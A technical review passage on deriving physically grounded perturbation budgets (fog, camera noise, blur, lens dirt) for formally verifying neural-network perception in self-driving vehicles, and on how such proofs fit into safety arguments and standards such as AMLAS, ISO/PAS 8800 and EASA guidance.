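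Ben-Daoued, Duthon and Bernardin (2023), in *SWEET*, compared simple fog models with a simulation that traces individual light paths. They found differences in contrast that could strongly affect obstacle detection. *Generation of Synthetic Non-Homogeneous Fog by Discretized Radiative Transfer Equation* reports that a fuller model of light transport produces images closer to a real foggy photograph than Koschmieder's law does, especially where the fog is uneven.

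In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, a study of networks that steer a simulated car, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) fitted Koschmieder's law to the fog in the driving simulator CARLA. The fitted formula explained 85% of the variation in the road area, but the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, and they abandoned the formula. This suggests that an engineer should compare the network's outputs as well as the pixels. It does not establish which fog is closer to reality, because CARLA's fog is also a model.

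Estimates of β are hardest to check in open-air fog, because nobody can obtain the true value at every point. Ding and colleagues recorded 52 foggy drives near Edinburgh and had to judge their estimates by eye. In two of the drives, the fog visibly thickened or thinned along the road, so they assume that β is constant only within a small area around the car. They exclude rain and snow, whose particles vary too much in space and time for this model.

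Conditions in a fog hall are known. THI's *Fog system*, a test facility at a technical university in Ingolstadt, Germany, covers 65 m and can lower visibility to 10 m. At 100 m visibility, a target at the far end would keep 14% of its contrast. An engineer could film targets at several distances, check whether their contrast follows the predicted curve, and widen the range of β by the largest discrepancy. The hall has no sky, so the airlight would still have to come from outdoor recordings.

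### Brightness, blur and dirt

Other disturbances also have a physical parameter that an engineer can measure.

| Disturbance | Parameter | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure error | Factor applied to all raw values | Film a grey card under known light |
| Stray light, which lowers contrast | Offset added to raw values | Film a dark target beside a bright lamp |
| Motion blur | Length of the blur in pixels | Log the turning rate and exposure time |
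| Lens dirt | Share of light blocked at each pixel | Film a white and a black panel through the dirty lens |

Engineers can calculate motion blur from quantities that most vehicles already record. If a car turns at 20° per second and the exposure lasts a thirtieth of a second, the camera rotates by 0.67° in that time. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, this smears each point over about 12 pixels. At an exposure of a thousandth of a second, the smear is only a third of a pixel.

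Dirt with brightness c that blocks a share m of the light at a pixel changes the pixel's value from x to (1 − m)x + mc. The two panels give two equations per pixel, enough to find m and c. It is harder to find out how dirty lenses become in use. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, list the ways a vehicle camera can fail, including dirt, condensation, ice and sand on the lens. They wanted to rate the risk of each failure but lacked the reference data for credible ratings. A carmaker could collect such data for dirt by filming the panels whenever a car comes in for service.

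### Formulas as input sets

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, model the disturbance as extra layers in front of the network. Their method covers affine transformations, such as shifting or enlarging the image, and photometric ones, which turn each pixel value p into μp + ν, where μ changes the contrast and ν the brightness. They encode the transformation and the network as a single mixed-integer linear program, a method that is complete in principle. In their example, a brightened copy of a handwritten digit was farther from the original in the ℓ∞ norm than a noisy copy that was harder to read.

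Fog on an object at a single distance is also a photometric transformation, with μ = t and ν = A(1 − t), provided the verifier works on values proportional to light. For the sign at 50 m and an airlight between 163 and 218, the permitted pairs (μ, ν) fill a triangle with corners at (1, 0), (0.22, 127) and (0.22, 169). A few linear inequalities describe this triangle, as the method requires. If objects are at several distances, t follows a different curve in β at each distance, and the verifier needs linear bounds like those that Durand and colleagues use for camera movement.

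Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, verify a simpler version of haze,

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC,

where C is the haze colour and ε runs from 0 to 1. They call ε a proxy for density, and it is the same across the whole image regardless of distance. For a sign, which is at one distance, ε is simply 1 − t, so an engineer can convert it. Fog with 100 m visibility corresponds to ε = 0.78 for a sign at 50 m and 0.45 for one at 20 m.

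This conversion gives their results a physical meaning. They list the lowest ε at which each of two small networks fails on each of six speed-limit signs. Ten of the twelve values are clearly above 0.45, but only two exceed 0.78. So if the photographs were proportional to light and C matched the real airlight, both networks could read most of these signs at 20 m in the thickest permitted fog, but few at 50 m. The ℓ∞ radius would not have predicted these haze limits. On one sign, both networks had the same radius of 0.002, yet one tolerated haze up to 0.45 and the other only up to 0.23.

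Which network is better can also depend on the ODD limit. In tests without formal proof, the larger network that was most accurate on clear images became less accurate than another once ε exceeded about 0.7. For signs at 50 m, that corresponds to a visibility of 124 m, so the choice between the two would depend on whether the vehicle has to stop operating when visibility falls to 150 m or to 100 m.

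Tying a formula to real conditions requires a measured range for its parameter and evidence that the formula describes the disturbance. None of these verification studies provides either for a vehicle camera.

### Example images as input sets

The engineer can also supply images instead of a formula and verify their convex hull, as in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*. For the sign in fog, the convex hull of three images (clear air, fog with a dull airlight, and fog with a bright airlight) is exactly the triangle above.

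The hull is less suitable for disturbances that change position. Averaging an image that has a dirt spot on the left of the lens with one that has a spot on the right produces two half-transparent spots, not one spot in the middle. The paper makes a similar reservation about changes of viewpoint.

Its experiments use very small ranges. A network that locates reference points on a parked aircraft received images whose brightness varied by at most two grey levels, or whose contrast varied by at most 1%. At one setting of the permitted error, the verifier proved 57% of cases for a brightness change of one grey level and 56% for two. The small drop is encouraging, but fog at the ODD limit removes 78% of the contrast of an object at 50 m, far more than the 1% tested.

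Ghalan and colleagues verify much stronger disturbances. They use a hull of only two images, a clear frame and a frame with fog, night or low sun. CARLA renders both from the same camera position, and a number s between 0 and 1 sets the position on the line between them. At each point along the road, the verifier bounds how far the network's steering can drift from its value on the clear frame. The average drift over the road must stay below a tolerance derived from the lane width.

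On an urban road, a network trained only on clear images drifted by 0.69 times the tolerance in full fog and 0.37 times in full low sun, so it would have passed a check of these two end points alone. The worst drift at any single strength was 1.01 times the tolerance in fog, at s = 0.41, and 1.87 times in low sun, at s = 0.60. The car also left its lane on every lap in both conditions. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to the intermediate strengths, but the laps used full-strength fog and low sun, so the explanation is incomplete.

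Blending a clear image with a foggy one is not the same as thinning the fog. In an equal blend of a clear image and one at 100 m visibility, an object 10 m away looks as it would at a visibility of about 216 m, while an object 100 m away looks as it would at about 465 m, and no uniform fog does both. The worst case at s = 0.41 may therefore be an image that fog cannot produce. Rendering several fog densities would help to check this.

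How well such a set matches reality depends on the source of the images. Real photographs would be best, but the clear and foggy frames must show the same scene from the same position. Ghalan and colleagues rejected a dataset of real photographs because the paired images came from separate drives and so differed in viewpoint and traffic as well as weather. A fixed roadside camera could record suitable pairs if nothing in the scene moved.

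### Learned models of weather

Snow has no simple formula, but *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that learns the disturbance from data. A generative model trained to produce altered images feeds the classifier, and the verifier checks the combined network over a range of the generator's control values. The method gave more precise results than earlier verification techniques on altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

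The generator's training images are then the only link to real snow. If they contain no heavy snowfall, the set may not contain any, and the proof will not reveal the gap. The control values also have no physical unit, so an engineer cannot enter an ODD limit in millimetres of snow per hour. The work on keypoint detection avoids using a generator as the specification because the generator can bias the verification result and users have little control over the changes it makes.

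One way to test a generator is to collect new photographs of snow with a measured snowfall rate and search for control values that reproduce each one. The share of photographs that the generator can reproduce with control values in the verified range would estimate the coverage.

### Severity levels and situation grids

Corruption benchmarks are hard to use as a source of ranges because their severity levels may not correspond to measured quantities. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) altered 7,481 lidar scenes with 25 types of corruption, including rain, snow and fog, at six severities each. Detection accuracy fell by an average of 11 percentage points across eight detectors. The benchmark's designers chose the severity steps, so coping with severity 4 does not show that a detector meets any limit that an ODD could state in metres of visibility.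 Descriptions of real recordings can be just as vague. The paper's survey describes the fog in one dataset only as "dense" or "light".

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, a position paper by Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, instead addresses how to avoid leaving out a disturbance. It starts from a list of camera noise factors in five groups, gives each factor a few states, such as "normal", "low" and "high", and then lists the combinations of states within each group.

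| Group | Examples | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between units | Lens shape, dark current | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics, degraded lens | 36 |
| Usage | Scratches, obstructions, impact | 108 |
| Environment | Low light, extreme temperature | 12 |
| Interaction with the vehicle | Windscreen distortion, power supply | 24 |

Each combination becomes part of a safety requirement, such as that the vehicle must detect pedestrians near a crossing from 50 m away under those conditions. Each grid covers only one group, but a camera can have a scratched lens and a weak power supply on a dark night. Crossing all five groups gives 72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24, or about 80 million combinations. At one second per certificate, certifying a single nominal image under all of them would take about two and a half years.

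The approach removes impossible combinations, but this helps little. For four of the groups, the published total equals the product of the numbers of states in the table, so the approach removes none. Only the usage grid shrinks, from 144 combinations to 108. One dependency, between a vibrating mount and a misplaced sensor, links two groups, so it cannot rule out combinations in a grid for either group alone.

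The states have no magnitudes either. For lens scratches, "low" means tolerable for AI perception and "high" means that the scratch impairs object detection. Both definitions depend on the network, so a scratch rated "high" for one network would be rated "low" for a more robust one. A budget would need a magnitude such as the share of light that the scratch scatters. Fog would need a separate entry because it is not among the 22 factors in the table.

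### Adding ranges together

Suppose exposure error changes the brightness of a white sign by up to ±10 grey levels, differences between sensors by up to ±6 and temperature by up to ±3. In the worst case they add up to ±19. The root-sum-of-squares rule gives a smaller range, √(10² + 6² + 3²) or about ±12, because independent errors rarely all reach their limits in the same direction.

The smaller figure is justified if the errors are independent, average to zero and are roughly normal, and if each limit is the same number of standard deviations. It then covers the same share of cases as each separate limit. For two errors of ±10, the combined limit is 14 if they are independent, 17 if their correlation is 0.5, and 20 if they always move together. Dirt doesn't average to zero, because it nearly always removes light from a white sign. The engineer should add its average effect in full and apply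 the square-root rule only to the variation around that average.

An ODD limit is not a random error, because a car that enters fog with 100 m visibility may stay in it for thousands of frames. The budget therefore has to contain the full range of β, whatever the other disturbances do. The same applies to fixed differences between cameras.

If the verifier accepts a separate range for each parameter, the engineer does not have to add the effects by hand. The ranges form a box, which the verifier searches for the worst combination. By the union bound, if each of five ranges misses at most one frame in a thousand, the box misses at most five in a thousand. The square-root rule corresponds to an ellipsoid inside this box that excludes the corners, where several parameters are extreme at once.

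The vehicle sometimes operates in the conditions at those corners. In low light, a camera lengthens its exposure and raises its gain, so blur and noise increase together. For the example camera, a bright day might mean blur of a third of a pixel and noise of 1.8 grey levels, while a dark night means 12 pixels and 7.5 grey levels. An ellipsoid could exclude the combination of long blur and strong noise, which occurs on every dark night. A box includes that combination, but also includes long blur with daytime noise, which may never occur. Dividing the ODD into bands of light level, each with its own blur and noise ranges, avoids both errors.

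Fog also affects the lidar and the camera together. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so at 50 m in the thickest permitted fog only 5% of its clear-air power returns, while the camera keeps 22% of the contrast. Mohamed and Huang set the fog for both sensors with a single visibility value. In their simulation, a lidar point appears closer to the car if the fog's reflection is stronger than the object's. For a network that uses both sensors, the fog's attenuation coefficient β should be one shared parameter, because two independent ones would allow a clear image with a foggy point cloud.

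This choice changed the result in the steering study. The network trained on all conditions stayed within tolerance on the urban road when one fog strength applied to the entire route. When the verifier could set a different strength at each of 133 points, the average drift reached 1.18 times the tolerance, and Ghalan and colleagues refused the certificate. Real fog falls between these extremes because it varies along a road, but not in whichever way most disturbs the steering at each point.

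### The order of effects

Fog changes the light before the sensor adds noise, so the perturbation set must apply fog first and then noise. For the example camera, a dark part of the sign at 40 grey levels has noise of about 1.1 in clear air. Fog raises the grey level to 178, where the noise is 2.2, and reduces the contrast of the sign to 36. If the engineer added noise to the clear image and then applied fog, the fog formula would reduce the noise to 0.24, about a ninth of the correct value.

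Motion blur has to come before noise for a similar reason, since a blur of 12 pixels would otherwise average independent noise down by a factor of 3.5. Dirt belongs between them, because it moves with the camera and motion does not smear it. The network's input is therefore

x′ = ISP(dirt(blur(fog(J))) + noise),

with the width of the noise calculated from the value that reaches the sensor. Camera movement belongs between fog and blur, since it changes where each part of the scene appears. The nominal recording must also be free of the disturbances that the formula adds. A clear image taken through a dirty lens already contains the dirt, and adding more would count it twice.

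### The cost of more parameters

Each additional physical parameter multiplies the computation. To get tight bounds, Ghalan and colleagues divided the strength range at each point into 16 intervals. With only four, one bound came out at 1.07 times the tolerance, so using far fewer than 16 would make some proofs fail. If every parameter needs 16 intervals, three parameters give 4,096 combinations of intervals and five give about a million. A calculation that takes three minutes for one parameter would take about 13 hours for three and more than four months for five. Ghalan and colleagues leave combined disturbances to future work.

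Adding images to a hull takes less computation, at least in small numbers. In the aircraft experiments, each altered image contained an added object. When the objects did not cover the aircraft, going from two altered images to four raised the average time from 38 to 73 seconds. When the objects overlapped the aircraft, the share of proved cases also fell, from 42% to 28%.

An engineer can reduce the number of intervals by dividing only the parameters to which the network is sensitive, or by verifying only the few combinations that are likely in the ODD. The sampling certificates of Anderson and Sojoudi avoid the growth, but they require a joint probability distribution for fog, dirt and light. To measure that distribution, a carmaker would have to record all three on the same vehicles over several seasons.

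## What a safety argument can claim

A robustness proof covers one network and one set of inputs, so it cannot show on its own that vehicles are safe on the road. For example, a carmaker may want to claim that camera noise will not make its vehicles misread stop signs. The proof supports that claim only when combined with five others, each of which needs its own evidence.

### From the proof to the road

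| Claim | Evidence | If ε is conventional |
|---|---|---|
| The budget covers real perturbations at a stated rate | Noise measurements, a noise model and a coverage test | No support |
| The network is robust over the budget | The verifier's proof | Proved for a set that may be smaller than the budget |
| The decision at the nominal input is correct | A label that does not depend on the network | Same evidence |
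| The correct decision stays the same throughout the set | Expert review of the most extreme images in the set | Easy to support if ε is small |
| The certified inputs represent the ODD | Scenes drawn at random from the ODD | Same evidence |
| The budget stays valid | New measurements as sensors age and software changes | No measured value to compare with |

A conventional ε has one advantage, which is that few people would doubt a stop sign is still a stop sign after each pixel changes by one grey level. That assumption needs checking for a night-time budget that lets bright pixels change by 67 grey levels.

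Some of these claims hold only for a share of cases, and the union bound adds their exception rates together. Suppose noise exceeds the budget in one frame in a million, and a verifier proves a correct and robust decision for 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen scenes. The 50 scenes without a proof then account for nearly all the remaining doubt, and a stricter miss rate would barely reduce it. Even if all 1,000 scenes had a proof, the 95% upper bound on the share of failing scenes would be 0.3%, or 3,000 times the budget's miss rate. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take three million scenes, or almost six years of computing at one minute per proof.

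The permitted miss rate can also be higher if the vehicle sees each sign many times. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which a detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames recorded within 80 metres of it. If noise were allowed to cause all of the 5% of misses, the 64-by-64-pixel crop with σ = 1.8 would need ε = 8.3, compared with 11.7 for one miss in a million. This allowance makes sense only for disturbances that change from frame to frame, not for a fixed mounting error.

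Signs need to be labelled carefully because a proof around a misread sign shows only that the misreading is stable. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of retinal images in which the same model's measured error was 30% lower, in relative terms, when three specialists settled labelling disagreements by adjudication instead of a majority vote. For a distant road sign, the labeller can look at a later frame taken from closer up.

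Some wrong outputs are more dangerous than others. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less harmful than reading it as 70 mph. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe targeted robustness, a property that rules out one particular wrong label for every input in the set. A verifier may be able to prove this over a larger set than full robustness, because it is a weaker property. If full robustness fails at 12/255, the carmaker might still be able to claim that noise of that size never causes a 40 mph sign to be read as 70 mph.

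The certified scenes must also come from the camera the vehicle will use and the roads it will drive on. In the stop-sign example, the vehicle is meant for the United Kingdom, but the images come from Germany and from a different camera. Paterson and colleagues justify this by removing irrelevant signs and stating that the cameras have comparable performance and identical resolution. That would not be enough to support a claim about noise, because two cameras with the same resolution can differ greatly in noise. A photon transfer measurement of both cameras would show whether their noise is comparable.

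### Ageing sensors and new software

A budget derived from new cameras may be too small for old ones, because electronics age, lenses degrade and pollutants get into the camera. A parked vehicle can easily check its camera's temporal noise by subtracting two frames of a motionless scene, as in the photon transfer method. If the crop has uniform brightness and independent noise, its 12,288 values give σ to within about 0.6%, which is precise enough to detect a 10% rise. Two frames are too few to estimate the tails well, however, so the carmaker also needs occasional long recordings from older vehicles.

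Retraining the network or running it at a lower numerical precision invalidates every certificate but leaves the budget unchanged. An update to the image signal processor (ISP) can change both the noise and the nominal images, so it requires new measurements and new proofs. A change to the exposure control may push the camera to gains that nobody measured, even if the network and the ISP stay the same. Each certificate should therefore list the network version, the ISP version and the range of gains to which it applies.

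### A certificate at 1/255

Suppose the carmaker has a certificate at ε = 1/255, a radius that also appears in the 2026 competition, and that its camera has mid-scale daytime noise of σ = 1.8 grey levels. The probability that the noise changes a single value by at most one grey level is

2Φ(1/1.8) − 1 ≈ 0.42.

Fewer than half of the values stay inside. If the crop's 12,288 values are independent, the probability that all of them do is

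0.42¹²²⁸⁸ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶⁰⁰.

No camera will record such a frame. A typical frame has about 7,100 values outside the range, and most frames have at least one value off by more than 7 grey levels.

Rounding makes little difference. If the camera and the nominal image both use whole grey levels, changes of up to about 1.5 can round down to 1. This raises the share of single values inside to about 59%, but the share of complete frames inside is still only about 10⁻²⁸⁰⁰. Correlated noise matters more. If all the values move together, 42% of frames are inside before rounding. No correlation can raise that share further, because a frame is inside only when every one of its values is.

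The network may still classify all these frames correctly, because random noise is far less harmful than the worst case, but the certificate at 1/255 is not evidence that it will. The carmaker can truthfully say that the network gives the same answer for every image within one grey level of the nominal one. To claim that camera noise will not change the answer, the carmaker needs a larger certified radius, a random-noise certificate or tests on recorded frames.

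The same proof would be adequate for a quieter camera. With σ = 0.15, a radius of one grey level (1/255) covers 6.5 standard deviations, so at most one frame in a million would fall outside it. Some daytime images may have noise this low after processing and downsizing. Without a noise measurement, nobody can tell whether the radius covers almost every frame or none.

With a certificate at the derived budget of 12/255, the carmaker could claim that, on the certified scenes, temporal noise changes a correct decision in at most one frame in a million. That claim would hold only in daylight, at the measured gains and temperatures, and for noise with approximately normal tails.

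### Starting from the largest certified radius

Instead of choosing a set first, an engineer can calculate how large a perturbation the network tolerates and then compare the result with the sensor. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed this for whole classifiers. For a class m, they look for the largest bound Φₘ such that

|ε₁| + |ε₂| + … + |ε_d| < Φₘ

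never pushes m out of the k most probable classes. The bound must hold for every possible input that the network assigns to m with enough confidence, not just for recorded images. They encode the problem as a mixed-integer program.

Cheng and colleagues call the result a "formal interface" between the sensors and the network. One team could design a network that tolerates a certain error, and another could choose sensors whose error stays below that limit. This division of work is attractive, but their measure is hard to use for camera noise. Their experiments set k to 2, which only requires the original class to stay in the top two. A vehicle would act on the wrong label if that class dropped to second place, so k has to be 1 to keep the decision unchanged.

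A limit on the sum of absolute changes is also a poor fit for noise. With σ = 1.8, the absolute changes in the crop add up to about 17,600 grey levels in a typical frame. A bound that large would let 69 values change from black to white, and the network would have to withstand this for every confident input.

Working with individual images is easier. *Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, uses the critical epsilon, the largest radius at which the network is robust around a given image. A verifier can find this radius by trying several values, but in practice it often returns only a lower bound. The robustness margin is a low quantile of the critical epsilons of many images. If the 5% quantile is 3 grey levels, the network is robust at that radius for 95% of the images it classifies correctly.

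They argue that this makes engineers less dependent on a domain expert to pick ε, because a permitted error rate such as 5% is more familiar. That is true for comparing two networks. In their experiments, about 200 images were enough to identify the more robust network reliably, or 100 if they assumed that the critical epsilons follow a log-normal distribution. For a vehicle, somebody still has to decide whether a margin of 3 grey levels is enough, and that depends on the camera. The margin also excludes misclassified images, so a network with poor accuracy can still have a large one.

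Claiming a small error rate requires many more images. A claim of one in a thousand needs about 3,000 images without a single exception. A fitted log-normal curve could give an answer from fewer images, but it would have to extrapolate into a tail that nobody has observed, as the normal model does for sensor noise.

The union bound converts an image's critical epsilon into a guaranteed limit on the share of frames missed. For the crop with σ = 1.8, a critical epsilon of 9.7 grey levels limits the misses to one frame in a thousand. The calculation also works in reverse. If the carmaker accepts only one miss in a million frames, the same critical epsilon allows camera noise of at most 9.7/6.5 = 1.5 grey levels. The purchasing department could put that figure in the camera specification, which is roughly the interface that Cheng and colleagues had in mind.

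Paterson and colleagues use the same approach for fog. In an illustrative plot, their stop-sign detector meets its accuracy requirement up to a haze level of 0.5. They argue that the robustness requirement is met if 0.5 exceeds the level expected in normal operation, but they do not derive that expected level. Koschmieder's law can supply it. If pixel values are proportional to light, a haze level of 0.5 leaves half of the contrast. For a sign 80 m away, this corresponds to a visibility of

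V = 80 × ln(20)/ln(2) ≈ 346 m.

The argument at 80 m would not cover a vehicle that may drive in thicker fog than this. At 20 m, the same haze level corresponds to a visibility of 86 m.

### The smallest noise that causes an accident

A single wrong decision may do no harm, because the vehicle can correct it in the next frame. *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (Krish, Mata and colleagues, 2024) therefore calculates how much sensor noise it takes to make a controlled system reach an unsafe state, such as a collision.

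The algorithm starts from one state and builds a tree of possible futures. At each state, it uses a verifier and a binary search to find the smallest sensor error that would make the network choose each of the other actions. It always extends the branch that needs the least noise, measured as the largest error at any step on that branch. The noise on the first branch to reach an unsafe state is the minimum needed to reach one. If the error at every step stays below that value, the system cannot reach an unsafe state from this starting point within the simulated time.

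Krish and colleagues tested four simulated systems, including a lunar lander and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and in all four found unsafe sequences with errors below 1% of the sensor's range. How much this matters depends on the sensor. For a lidar with a range of 200 m, 1% is 2 m, far more than the few centimetres of error on a datasheet. For a sensor whose noise reaches 1% of its range, the result would be a serious warning. The errors are also the worst possible at each step, and random noise would rarely produce them in that order.

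The guarantee holds for one starting state at a time. The search over many starting states uses Bayesian optimisation, which samples promising states and may miss the worst one. The method also needs a controller with a fixed list of actions and a simulator that predicts the next state. The tested networks receive a few numbers instead of an image. Applying the method to a driving camera would mean simulating the camera image after every possible action.

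Both approaches still need a derived budget, but only after verification, so one set of critical epsilons can serve several cameras. The shape of the perturbation set must still be chosen before verification. A single number can describe the size of a ball, or of a box whose proportions follow from the camera's noise curve. But when noise, yaw and fog are combined, there is no single largest set, because the network may tolerate less yaw as fog increases.

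The engineer may also adjust the budget to fit the verification result. After finding a critical epsilon of 9.7, for example, they might be tempted to accept one miss in a thousand because that rate gives a budget within 9.7. Fixing the miss rate before the verification prevents this.

### Violations that are not mistakes

A verifier can find a counterexample even when the network's label is reasonable. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues show a handwritten 0 that α,β-CROWN altered until the network classified it as a 6. The altered digit looks like a 6, so a person might accept the new label, even though the change in label violates the definition of local robustness.

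Afzal and colleagues call such cases false positives and counted them for networks from the verification competition. They replaced the human expert with a group of other networks, which could assign several labels to the same image. Because this substitute makes errors, they also checked the results for two networks by eye, at a radius of 0.03, or about 8 grey levels. They counted 79 false positives among 695 violations (11%) for a network that reads digits, and 35 among 615 (6%) for a CIFAR-10 network.

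They then changed the property to let the network give any label the group had assigned to the original image. For the digit network, false positives fell to 22 of 682 violations, but the number of verified images rose only from 294 to 307 out of about 1,000. Roughly nine in ten of the original violations were mistakes by human judgment too, so a carmaker cannot dismiss a failed proof by pointing to ambiguous images.

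The idea could matter more for road signs in fog, where a person may not be able to tell a distant 30 from an 80. A sensible requirement might then accept either label, as long as the vehicle obeys the lower limit until it is closer.

An expert on cameras could also object to a violation because no camera would produce the image. This objection is partly testable. For the crop with σ = 1.8, independent noise has a Euclidean length of about 200 grey levels, which hardly varies from frame to frame. A counterexample at a corner of the ball with ε = 11.7 has a length of about 1,300, so sensor noise will not produce it, although an attacker might. A counterexample with a length near 200 deserves more attention, but it could still be a very unlikely pattern. Discarding implausible counterexamples does not complete the proof, since a plausible one may remain undiscovered, but their implausibility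 suggests that a random-noise certificate would be a better next step than retraining the network.

### What standards and guidance require

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Under the 2021 guidance, the safety requirements must always include robustness, and a developer who uses formal verification must document why the formal property adequately represents the safety requirement. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a proof for pixel changes below 0.06, or about 15 grey levels, reveals little about robustness in rain. They consider ε meaningful only once it has been translated into quantities that matter in context. A budget derived from sensor noise meets this condition because its ε starts as a physical quantity, unlike a radius copied from earlier papers.

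The guidance leaves the ranges to domain experts. In the 2025 stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues grade rain and fog as none, low, medium or high, and also set levels for glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage. That gives 1,728 combinations, but most of the levels have no physical unit. Paterson and colleagues also say that local robustness "can lose semantic meaning" and that formal methods do not yet scale to many industrial networks.

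AMLAS assumes that earlier safety work has set the requirements for the whole system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, states this assumption explicitly. The earlier work includes ISO 21448, the 2022 standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle function has limitations but no fault. In their position paper on situation coverage, Shahbeigi and colleagues criticise both AMLAS and ISO 21448 for recognising that robustness matters without specifying how to identify the full range of degraded conditions. A carmaker can therefore follow both and still have no method for deriving a noise range.

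In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its specification for AI safety in road vehicles. It provides a general framework for safety requirements and assurance arguments across many kinds of AI. Because it is so broad, it is unlikely to specify how to derive the perturbation budget ε from a particular camera's noise.

ISO/IEC (2025) makes the most direct request for a justified range in 24029-3, a standard on statistical methods for assessing neural networks that was still a draft for comment in December 2025. Developers should describe the type, variability and intensity of the perturbations "along with a justification", but the draft doesn't prescribe a method for justifying them. Developers must also justify their thresholds, test meaningful combinations of perturbations, and regularly collect new data once the system is in use. The companion standard for formal methods, 24029-2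 (ISO/IEC, 2023), defines criteria such as stability over a domain.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explicitly mentions sensor noise in the second version of its concept paper on machine learning, issued in March 2024, though its guidance does not bind carmakers. Applicants should verify that a network is stable throughout the operational design domain under the perturbations they anticipate in operation, such as sensor noise. A separate objective covers adverse conditions such as snow and fog. The system should also monitor whether its inputs stay within the domain, in both range and distribution. None of these objectives includes a procedure for calculating the anticipated noise.

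EASA has since released a proposed third version, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. In 2025 it also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), a second proposal was to follow in 2026.

The AI Act sets general obligations and leaves technical guidance to harmonised standards. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that these standards should depend on context, because robustness means little until somebody specifies which behaviour must remain stable and under which perturbations. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) similarly argues that existing certification practice can handle robustness as long as the developer can define the perturbations.

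A standard that prescribed one formula would probably be a mistake. A rule of 6.5σ, for example, would be far too narrow for noise with thick tails and would not fit a lidar that loses points. But letting developers choose any method makes their budgets hard to compare, since the choice of nominal input alone can raise ε from 12 to 21 grey levels. A standard could at least require developers to report the miss rate, the nominal input, the operating conditions and the result of a coverage test.

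### Larger hazards than noise

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that noise is the wrong thing to worry about, because a vehicle is more likely to fail when it meets an overturned lorry or an unfamiliar animal than when some pixels fluctuate by two grey levels. Noise budgets don't cover unfamiliar objects, so certificates for a thousand ordinary scenes don't show how the system will respond to one.

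The objection is right about what the certificate covers, but a safety argument consists of many claims, and the certificate supports only one. Noise affects every frame, including those that show unfamiliar objects, so the safety argument has to cover it. The guidance documents treat the two problems separately. EASA asks for tests on inputs outside the operational design domain in addition to the stability checks, and the ISO/IEC draft distinguishes robustness within the intended domain from robustness outside it. A carmaker with a sound noise certificate can use its test drives to look for rare objects instead of repeating the same scenes to see whether noise changes the result.

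This reply is convincing only if training for the certificate lowers accuracy very little. If worst-case training lowered a road-sign network's accuracy as much as it lowered the CIFAR-10 network's in *PRBench*, the vehicle would misread far more signs in good conditions than daytime noise would have affected. The carmaker would then do better to keep the more accurate network and support the noise claim with a random-noise certificate.
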